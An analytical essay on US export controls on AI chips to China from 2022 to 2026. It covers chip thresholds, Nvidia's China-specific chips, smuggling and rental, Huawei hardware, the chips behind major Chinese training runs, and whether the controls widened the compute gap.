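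The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips below the old thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the test for link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, as the National Law Review noted at the time. The change ended sales of the A800 and H800. IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts the H800's time on the market at nearly seven months.

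BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, Chinese companies could have bought a larger number of small chips that were as powerful in total as the restricted ones. The rule had two tiers for data-centre chips:

| Tier | Score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
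| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

In the lower tier, the exporter had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to object. Chips made for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

Nvidia had a new design, the H20, ready within weeks. In November 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described it as right at the limits for both performance and density. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Because that is just under 2,400, the H20 avoided even the notice requirement as long as its density stayed below 3.2, which required an area of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia met both limits by reducing the chip's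 speed while keeping the H100's large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of about 2.9.

The next table applies both rules to the five chips.

| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
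| H800 | 15,824 | Under 600 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

### What the H20 is good for

The H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same utilisation, 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year, and finishing in 54 days would have required about 13,700. The H20 might do slightly better than this because its fast memory and links reduce the time lost to moving data.

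The H20 is better than the H100 at generating text because its memory is faster. It can deliver 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.6 for the H100, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. At those rates, the H20 can do 37 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it reads from memory. The H100 can do about 275, but most of these go unused while a model is generating text. Patel and colleagues found the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20 loses that advantage when a model reads a long prompt, because the chip can then process many tokens at once, and arithmetic speed, not memory speed, limits the chip.

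When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, labs generated text mainly to serve customers, but reinforcement learning soon made text generation a large part of training too. By early 2025, IFP was arguing that chips like the H20 had become central to developing frontier models and that the United States should stop selling them to China.

Estimates of China's computing capacity depend on whether H20s are counted by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the US restriction of April 2025. It counts them as 220,000 H100 equivalents based on arithmetic speed, which implies about 1.5 million chips. In memory bandwidth, the same chips would match about 1.6 million H100s.

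### The chips behind the known runs

DeepSeek's first large cluster predates the export controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of 10,000 A100s built in 2021, when DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, still ran it. The team designed the system for small models and saved money on connections. Each group of eight chips shared one network link, and the team added faster links between pairs of chips only when large language models became important. The servers cost 60% as much as Nvidia's own and delivered 83% of the performance.

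The old cluster's 10,000 A100s had a combined 16-bit peak about 1.5 times that of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. To match the speed of the V3 run, each A100 would have had to sustain 70 trillion operations a second, about a third of the 220 trillion that An and colleagues measured on simple matrix multiplication. The cluster's weak connections and small memories would have made that hard for a model of V3's size. Still, before the first export controls, DeepSeek owned roughly enough raw computing power to train V3.

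DeepSeek's V3 is the only major Chinese model of 2024 with a precise public account of its hardware. IFP believes DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 mostly on H800s and H20s.

The evidence links H800s to Alibaba but not specifically to Qwen2.5. An and colleagues report that Alibaba built its network for training language models around H800s, and Nvidia had named Alibaba as a buyer. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Qwen2.5 model took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 5,000 H800s running at 35% of peak speed could have done that in under eight weeks.

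ByteDance probably trained Doubao-pro on H800s, or on a much larger number of older chips. An and colleagues mention a ByteDance cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. If these were H800s running at 35% of their peak, they could have performed the model's estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 12 weeks. The same number of A100s or A800s would have taken almost nine months.

The evidence for GLM-4 and Kimi is weaker still. Denain and Wu assumed in their cost estimates that Z.ai trained on H800s. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a cluster of H800s, but the company may have trained its earlier models on other chips.

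Tencent may have trained a large model on H20s despite their low speed. IFP infers this from Tencent's reports on Hunyuan-Large, a model about the size of V3. If so, Tencent may have broken a separate rule that bars using US chips, even unrestricted ones, in a Chinese "supercomputer". IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s in one facility would be enough to qualify as a supercomputer. IFP also suspects that DeepSeek's H800 cluster broke this rule. IFP was campaigning for a ban on the H20 at the time, and neither accusation is based on direct evidence of how the companies arranged their chips.

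### Why the rules took effect slowly

Export controls limit the chips a country can add without removing those it already has. An and colleagues still described their A100 cluster as a working system in August 2024, almost two years after the United States restricted that chip. Moonshot's report on K2, which was trained on H800s, came out 20 months after the H800 ban. Because chips stay useful for several years, a rule may not constrain a lab until it wants a larger cluster than its existing chips allow.

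Buyers can also stock up if they know a rule is coming. BIS argued that it had to act quickly in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The A800 and H800 had much the same effect as a delay, since they gave Chinese companies another year to buy chips with the full speed of the A100 and H100.

The Chinese models of 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor test of what the 2022 rule could do, because most of the chips that can be linked to them were chips that the rule never restricted or that companies had acquired before it took effect.

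### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip smuggling seems to have become a large business only after the October 2023 controls. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800, so they had little reason to pay extra for an illegal H100. Industry sources told Allen that large smuggling operations were running by early 2024. Later that year, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of sales worth more than $100 million.

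The US think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 169,000.

| Estimate for 2024 | Chips (90% interval) | H100 equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It estimated supply by collecting alleged cases from indictments and news reports, then scaling them up on the assumption that investigators and reporters discover about a quarter of smuggling. It estimated sales inside China by multiplying the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The second method comes from CNAS, so Epoch AI's estimate and CNAS's partly share assumptions, and their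 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips could account for the difference of more than $3 billion, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

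CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the share could be well above that median. China had about a million H20s by early 2025, according to IFP, with a combined arithmetic speed equal to that of about 150,000 H100s. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's central estimate for the chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

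A single smuggled shipment could be large enough for an important training run. A seller told the New York Times about an order for 2,000 chips, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But the national estimates don't show who ended up with the chips, and many sales were small. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, many of them selling a few dozen chips a month.

Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips abroad. In 2023, BIS cited reports that they were using foreign data centres and buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. To cover the subsidiaries, its new rule also required licences for chip exports to companies in other countries if they or their parent companies were headquartered in China. For cloud services, BIS only asked for comments on possible rules, such as requiring providers to identify their customers.

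How much compute Chinese labs rented in these years is less certain than how much they smuggled. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out foreign cloud use. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute includes Western cloud access but is for a later date. The one-quarter share reported in November 2026 may not apply to 2023 or 2024, when Chinese companies could still import more useful chips directly.

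### The memory controls of December 2024

The last major rule of this period targeted the high-bandwidth memory that China needs to make its own AI chips. It took effect on 2 December 2024, with a compliance date of 31 December for most provisions, according to *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), a notice to exporters. The rule covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that it also covers stacks made outside the United States if the product and the buyer meet certain conditions.

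Memory mattered because Huawei needed it to turn the processors it already had from TSMC into usable AI chips. RAND estimates that Huawei had about three million of these processors, enough to match the computing power of about a million H100s.

Buyers again had time to prepare, because word of the restrictions got out in July, five months before BIS issued them. IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of memory, while RAND thinks Chinese companies collected enough for the next few years. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei's stocks would allow it to make about a million 910Cs. In arithmetic speed, those would equal about 750,000 H100s, more than three times the combined speed of all the H20s that China imported.

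The rule also restricted only high-bandwidth memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

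## Chinese training runs under the export rules of 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's H20 without a US licence. By December 2026 they needed a licence for the H20, but they could also apply for one to buy the much faster H200, which the United States had previously barred them from buying. Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed off limits throughout. US officials say that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Blackwells, but they have made little evidence public, and both companies could have trained their 2026 models on older chips.

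The next table shows what each US decision allowed Chinese labs to add to the chips they already had.

| Date | US decision | What Chinese labs could lawfully add for training |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in every country | H20s, Chinese chips, chips rented abroad |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Chinese chips, chips rented abroad |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the January rule | No change inside China; foreign data centres can keep expanding |
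| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | H20s again, with a licence |
| November 2025 | The government decides against selling a reduced Blackwell chip | No change |
| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 licences case by case | H200s, with a licence |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences | Rented chips abroad, but not purchases without a licence |
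| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies need a licence | Less new rented capacity abroad |

### The global rule and the H20

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any user in any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule changed little for chip sales to China, which already needed a licence. It mattered more for rented compute, because fewer chips in Malaysia would have left fewer for Chinese companies to rent there. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no known Chinese run has reached.

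On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that using advanced chips to train AI models could help China's military intelligence or weapons programmes. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a model was meant for such uses. A Chinese company could still rent chips abroad to train an ordinary commercial model.

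Chinese labs lost access to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Nvidia told investors in April that the US government now required a licence to sell it to China. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August, President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The government then approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

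By October, China's own regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced capabilities. The Institute for Progress thought they may have wanted to make companies buy Chinese chips, or to press Washington into allowing sales of something better. It expected the ban to be temporary or limited, because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. Losing these chips mattered more for reinforcement learning and serving customers than for pre-training.

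### The reduced Blackwell chip

Nvidia proposed the B30A as a replacement. It would have had one of the B300's two processors and four of its eight memory stacks, giving half the performance for about half the price. In August 2025, Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30–50%.

Halving a chip's speed does little to limit a buyer who can afford twice as many. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. It also calculated how sales would affect each country's share of the AI chips made in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000, and that the United States would keep three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China. With no exports or smuggling, the ratio would be:

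6.89 million × 0.75 / 167,000 ≈ 31

If smugglers took 4% of American production, China would get about 276,000 more B300 equivalents, and the US advantage in new chips would shrink by nearly two-thirds, to a ratio of about 11.

| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | US compute divided by Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 |
| No legal exports, 4% smuggled | 11–12 |
| B30A exports, conservative case | 4 |
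| B30A and similar chips from other US companies, most aggressive case | 0.9 |

The conservative case assumes that China would buy 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The last case is much less likely, because it requires China to place very large orders and every US chip company to sell to it. In November 2025 the administration decided against selling the B30A.

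### The H200

A month later, on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 instead, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and is about a third faster than Huawei's 910C.

The day before the announcement, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that H200s, which belong to the Hopper generation, deliver about 70% as many 8-bit operations as B300s for each dollar spent on a training cluster. By that estimate, a Chinese lab using H200s could match a US cluster of B300s by spending roughly 50% more.

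That estimate depends on whether US labs train with 4-bit numbers. Unlike Hopper chips, Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, at three times their 8-bit speed. If US labs learned to use them throughout training, an H200 cluster that matched a B300 cluster would cost five times as much. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no frontier lab training this way at scale, though it expected some to explore 4-bit calculation in 2026.

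Even at 8 bits, a 50% premium would leave a start-up with a fixed budget with a third less training compute, though ByteDance could probably afford it. The Institute for Progress expected the Chinese government to pay some of the extra cost. If it did, the main limit on Chinese training runs would be how many H200s the US allowed to be sold, rather than the chips' quality.

The report estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether 4-bit numbers are used. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between about 1.3 and 6.7 times. The Institute for Progress favours strict controls, and unlimited sales were never likely, but the estimates show that the US lead depends heavily on how many H200s are sold.

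### The limits in the H200 rule

The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set such a limit. It took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800. The B300 scores about 40,000 on its 8-bit performance alone, which is over the limit.

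The B30A would exceed the limit because of its 4-bit speed. It could perform about 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 20,000, just below the limit. But it could perform about 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a score of 30,000, and the higher score counts.

Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The exporter has to show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take factory capacity from them. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the application must list any remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies.

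The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese lab could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

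A US licence is no use if the Chinese government blocks the purchase. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected strong demand for the H200 and noted that Beijing had not restricted it. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by the time BIS published its rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. The rule therefore shows only what the US was willing to consider selling, not how many H200s Chinese labs received.

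### Chips that Chinese companies bought abroad

The licence requirement of November 2023 covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS withdrew the rule and stopped enforcing that system, it also became unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, presents the license requirement for these items as continuous since 2023. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* gives the same interpretation of the law.

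Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department under President Biden, disagrees. According to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, he said that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips abroad, "very likely at scale", and that the purchases were legal because BIS had never stated clearly what it was enforcing. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports an unconfirmed claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way. If that is correct, the chips would add substantially to Chinese compute.

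The guidance allows "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS doesn't define the term and that it could cover several kinds of company. So even if McGuire is wrong about the law, some Chinese companies may still be training on Blackwells that their subsidiaries bought during that year.

The rule of 19 November 2026 extended the controls to cover rental as well as purchases. It restricts the chips that enter a data centre, so it is less suited to controlling the rental of chips already installed. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, takes a more direct approach and would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as it regulates their export. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, aims to make smuggling harder.

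In December 2026, a Chinese lab can lawfully train on chips it already owns, on Chinese chips, and on H20s or H200s if both governments approve the purchase. It can still rent Nvidia chips abroad, within the limits of the November rule. It has no realistic legal way to buy new Blackwells, in China or abroad.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Chinese chips are the least restricted alternative, but DeepSeek had trouble training on Huawei's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

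Unreliable hardware is less of a problem for running a model than for training one. When a chip running a model fails, it interrupts the requests it is handling, but the operator can send them to another machine. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure can stop all of them and force the lab to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Huawei's unstable software adds to this risk, especially in large clusters, according to the Institute for Progress.

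Huawei itself trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, with 8,192 Ascend processors and 13.2 trillion tokens. The run took about three times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's. If the processors were 910Bs running at 30–50% of their peak speed, it would have lasted 2.5 to 4.5 months. Ascend chips can therefore support a training run as large as those behind many leading Chinese models. But Huawei has the engineers who designed the chips, and Pangu Ultra is simpler to spread across many processors because it isn't a mixture-of-experts model.

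Z.ai has a stronger reason than most Chinese AI companies to use Chinese hardware. In January 2025 the US put it on the entity list, so suppliers need a licence to sell it any product covered by US export rules. A year later Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image is much smaller than Z.ai's main language models, so it is weak evidence about how the company trains them.

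Even a run on Huawei chips may depend on foreign factories. According to the Institute for Progress, every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 had a processor from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Pangu Ultra shows that Chinese engineers can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but not that China could have made the chips they used on its own.

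### The hardware behind DeepSeek-V4

According to its report on V4, DeepSeek used both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend processors to test its software for spreading a model's experts across many chips. This suggests that DeepSeek wants its models to run well on either, but it doesn't show which chips it used to train V4.

In February 2026, two months before DeepSeek released V4, a senior US official said the company had trained its latest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, possibly in breach of the export controls, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The official was presumably referring to V4.

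DeepSeek wouldn't have needed Blackwells for a training run the size of V4-Pro's. At V3's training speed per chip, the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have finished pre-training V4-Pro in a little over five months, and 10,000 H800s would have finished in about five weeks. DeepSeek could have bought those chips legally in 2023. The accusation that it used Blackwells is plausible, because they would have made the work faster and left more time for experiments, but V4's training compute isn't evidence for it.

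### What Kimi K3 required

Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed which chips it used to pre-train Kimi K3, or how many. K3's size alone isn't evidence that Moonshot used restricted chips. Its 2.78 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, which would fit in the memory of about 70 ordinary 80-gigabyte chips. Training requires several times as much memory for intermediate results, but labs have known for years how to divide that load across many chips. In 2021, Nvidia ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s.

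Tencent Technology, a Chinese news service, judges from the K3 technical report that Moonshot had resources similar to DeepSeek's. It thinks Moonshot had several thousand Hopper-class chips but not many of Nvidia's newest 72-chip systems. At the estimated 1.25 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, pre-training K3 on 5,000 H800s running at 35% of their peak speed would have taken between three and five and a half months, which is long for a final run but not impossible.

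Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot had a much larger cluster, of 20,000 Hopper chips from Alibaba. The cluster could have pre-trained K3 in three to six weeks if the chips were H800s or H200s, but would have needed five to nine months if they were H20s, which are also Hopper chips. Alibaba could have bought H800s freely in 2023 and H20s until April 2025, but H100s and H200s would have needed an export licence. Owning a Hopper cluster in China therefore doesn't show whether a company followed the rules.

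Moonshot's technical report names some Nvidia chips, but not as the hardware for pre-training. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot tested K3's programming ability by having it speed up code for the H200 and for another manufacturer's chips. Moonshot also published attention software that, on an H20, processes prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the previous version. Moonshot therefore had access to at least a few H200s and H20s by July 2026, but it could have rented the small number that these tests needed.

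### The US allegation about Blackwells

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and using restricted chips. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu, Reuters).

These two claims about chips have different legal consequences. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, the seller would have needed a licence wherever the servers were, unless McGuire is right about the gap in enforcement. Renting time on a Thai company's servers was generally lawful in July 2026, before the November rule. Moonshot could therefore have trained K3 partly on Blackwells without breaking US export rules.

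Kratsios also said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training, and he did not tie them to K3. Pre-training K3 in three months would have taken roughly 1,800 to 3,600 GB300s running at 35% of their peak 16-bit throughput, or 25 to 50 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Fewer chips would still have been useful for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers.

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusations (Stan, 2026, *White House*), though Nvidia has an interest in avoiding tighter controls. Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington didn't respond to Reuters' questions (Quartz, 2026).

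BIS then opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced US chips. Officials also held preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

In May, the Bangkok company SiamAI denied US accusations that it had exported $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, as Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (2026) reports. That earlier case concerns hardware allegedly shipped into China, whereas Kratsios said Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

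### The B300 servers in Qingyang

The most detailed public evidence linking Moonshot to Blackwells appeared in November, when Bloomberg described financing documents for a rental deal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises the documents, which describe an agreement, signed in August, for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% more than the usual US price, which suggests that B300s were very scarce in China.

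According to the documents, the owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a 200 million yuan loan from a Beijing bank secured by the servers and the Moonshot contract. The documents don't show how the seller got the servers, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had a US export licence.

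Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone could have corrected a false claim or removed a true one. A borrower might invent a contract with a well-known customer to get a loan. But Moonshot has reason to deny a real contract, since it is under US investigation and plans to list in Hong Kong early next year. Nvidia and Super Micro say they don't do business with the firms involved.

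Even if the documents are accurate, these servers didn't train K3, because Moonshot released the model in July and the deal dates from August. There would also have been far too few of them. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, for a total of 256. Running at 35% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would have needed between 21 and 42 months to pre-train K3.

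## Whether the controls lengthened the lag

The US export controls probably lengthened the compute lag. No published study seems to have measured by how much, and a shortage of money would have left most Chinese labs well behind anyway. The argument that the controls are responsible has three premises:

1. Chinese training compute fell further behind after the controls began.
2. The limit was chips, and not money, demand or talent.
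3. Without the controls, Chinese labs would have bought more chips and trained larger models.

### When the slowdown began

Growth in Chinese training compute slowed in October 2021 in Epoch AI's trend, or in April 2021 in the alternative fit. Both dates are well before the first chip rule, so the rule can't have caused the slowdown.

The data are much weaker evidence on whether the controls slowed growth again later. Epoch AI allowed each trend line only one break, so if Chinese growth slowed in 2021 and again in 2023, the fit would still show a single date. The data also end in January 2025, about 14 months after the ban on the H800. If that ban had immediately cut Chinese growth from 2.9-fold to twofold a year, Chinese runs at the end of the data would have been only about a third smaller than the old trend implied. A slowdown of that size would be hard to detect, because even a "confident"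 compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of three and labs were still training on H800s they already owned.

The controls could also have had an effect even though growth was steady. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first rule, gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to train large language models. Without the controls, their training compute might have grown faster in response.

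Several other causes could explain a break in 2021. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that the Chinese government provided significant compute funding for the country's early large models. Public money may have paid for a burst of large training runs that companies did not sustain. Chinese regulators were also cracking down on internet companies that year, and fined Alibaba a record amount in April.

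Part of the slowdown may come from missing data. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Chinese supercomputer announcements often led to US sanctions in those years, which probably made owners more secretive. The study's database gained fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, then more again in 2024. It covers computers rather than models, but undisclosed training runs would also look like slower growth.

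*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) describes an earlier US control, a 2020 rule that temporarily stopped TSMC from making Huawei's Ascend chips. This rule probably had little effect on training, since Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

The gap in training compute has grown since the controls began, but it was already growing, so the trend can't show how much the controls added.

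### Chips or money

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

A company that can't get good chips has less to spend money on, so low spending doesn't prove that money was the limit. But access to chips isn't enough by itself. European labs could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, yet the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of notable models. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, says that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital, as well as the chips, to compete.

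Some Chinese executives have mainly blamed a shortage of advanced chips. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the "most severe problem". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that US labs had ten to 100 times as much compute, but his estimate doesn't show what caused the gap.

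Liang seems to have changed his account by 2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes of a meeting at which Liang blamed both chip restrictions and China's lower investment. Liang reportedly said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused its next funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him, which suggests that at least some of the comments were genuine.

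By a rough calculation, Liang's claim would be true for a model with 800 billion active parameters. Training it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour for H800s running at 35% of their peak speed, the run would cost about $250 million, a small part of the $7 billion DeepSeek had raised. But finishing it in three months would require about 58,000 H800s. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, so chips would limit this run more than money would.

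Money becomes the limit if such a large model needs more data. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the ratio Nesov considers best for a model of similar design, the run would need nearly six times as much compute. At $44,000 each, enough H800s to finish it in three months would cost about $15 billion, twice what DeepSeek had raised.

According to the same minutes, most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If so, the company more than doubled its hardware in that time despite the controls, which suggests that a lab with enough money could still get chips.

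Controls can also add to a company's shortage of money by raising the price of computing. If the disputed documents about Moonshot's B300 servers are accurate, the rent was about 4.5 times the usual US price, so a fixed budget would buy less than a quarter as much computing time. The effects of the controls therefore can't be fully separated from those of a lack of money.

### Shortage, surplus and scattered chips

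Some Chinese labs do not have enough chips to meet customer demand for their models. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, requests had pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to its limit. The company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its capacity for existing subscribers, according to TechNode (2026). Any company can run out of capacity after an unexpectedly popular launch, so the high prices of restricted chips are better evidence that the controls made such shortages harder to fix.

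Other evidence points to a surplus. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies run badly. In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). But in September 2026, Huawei said it couldn't meet demand for its own chips. Idle chips and a shortage can exist together, because chips spread over many small, unreliable data centres are little use to a lab that needs thousands working together.

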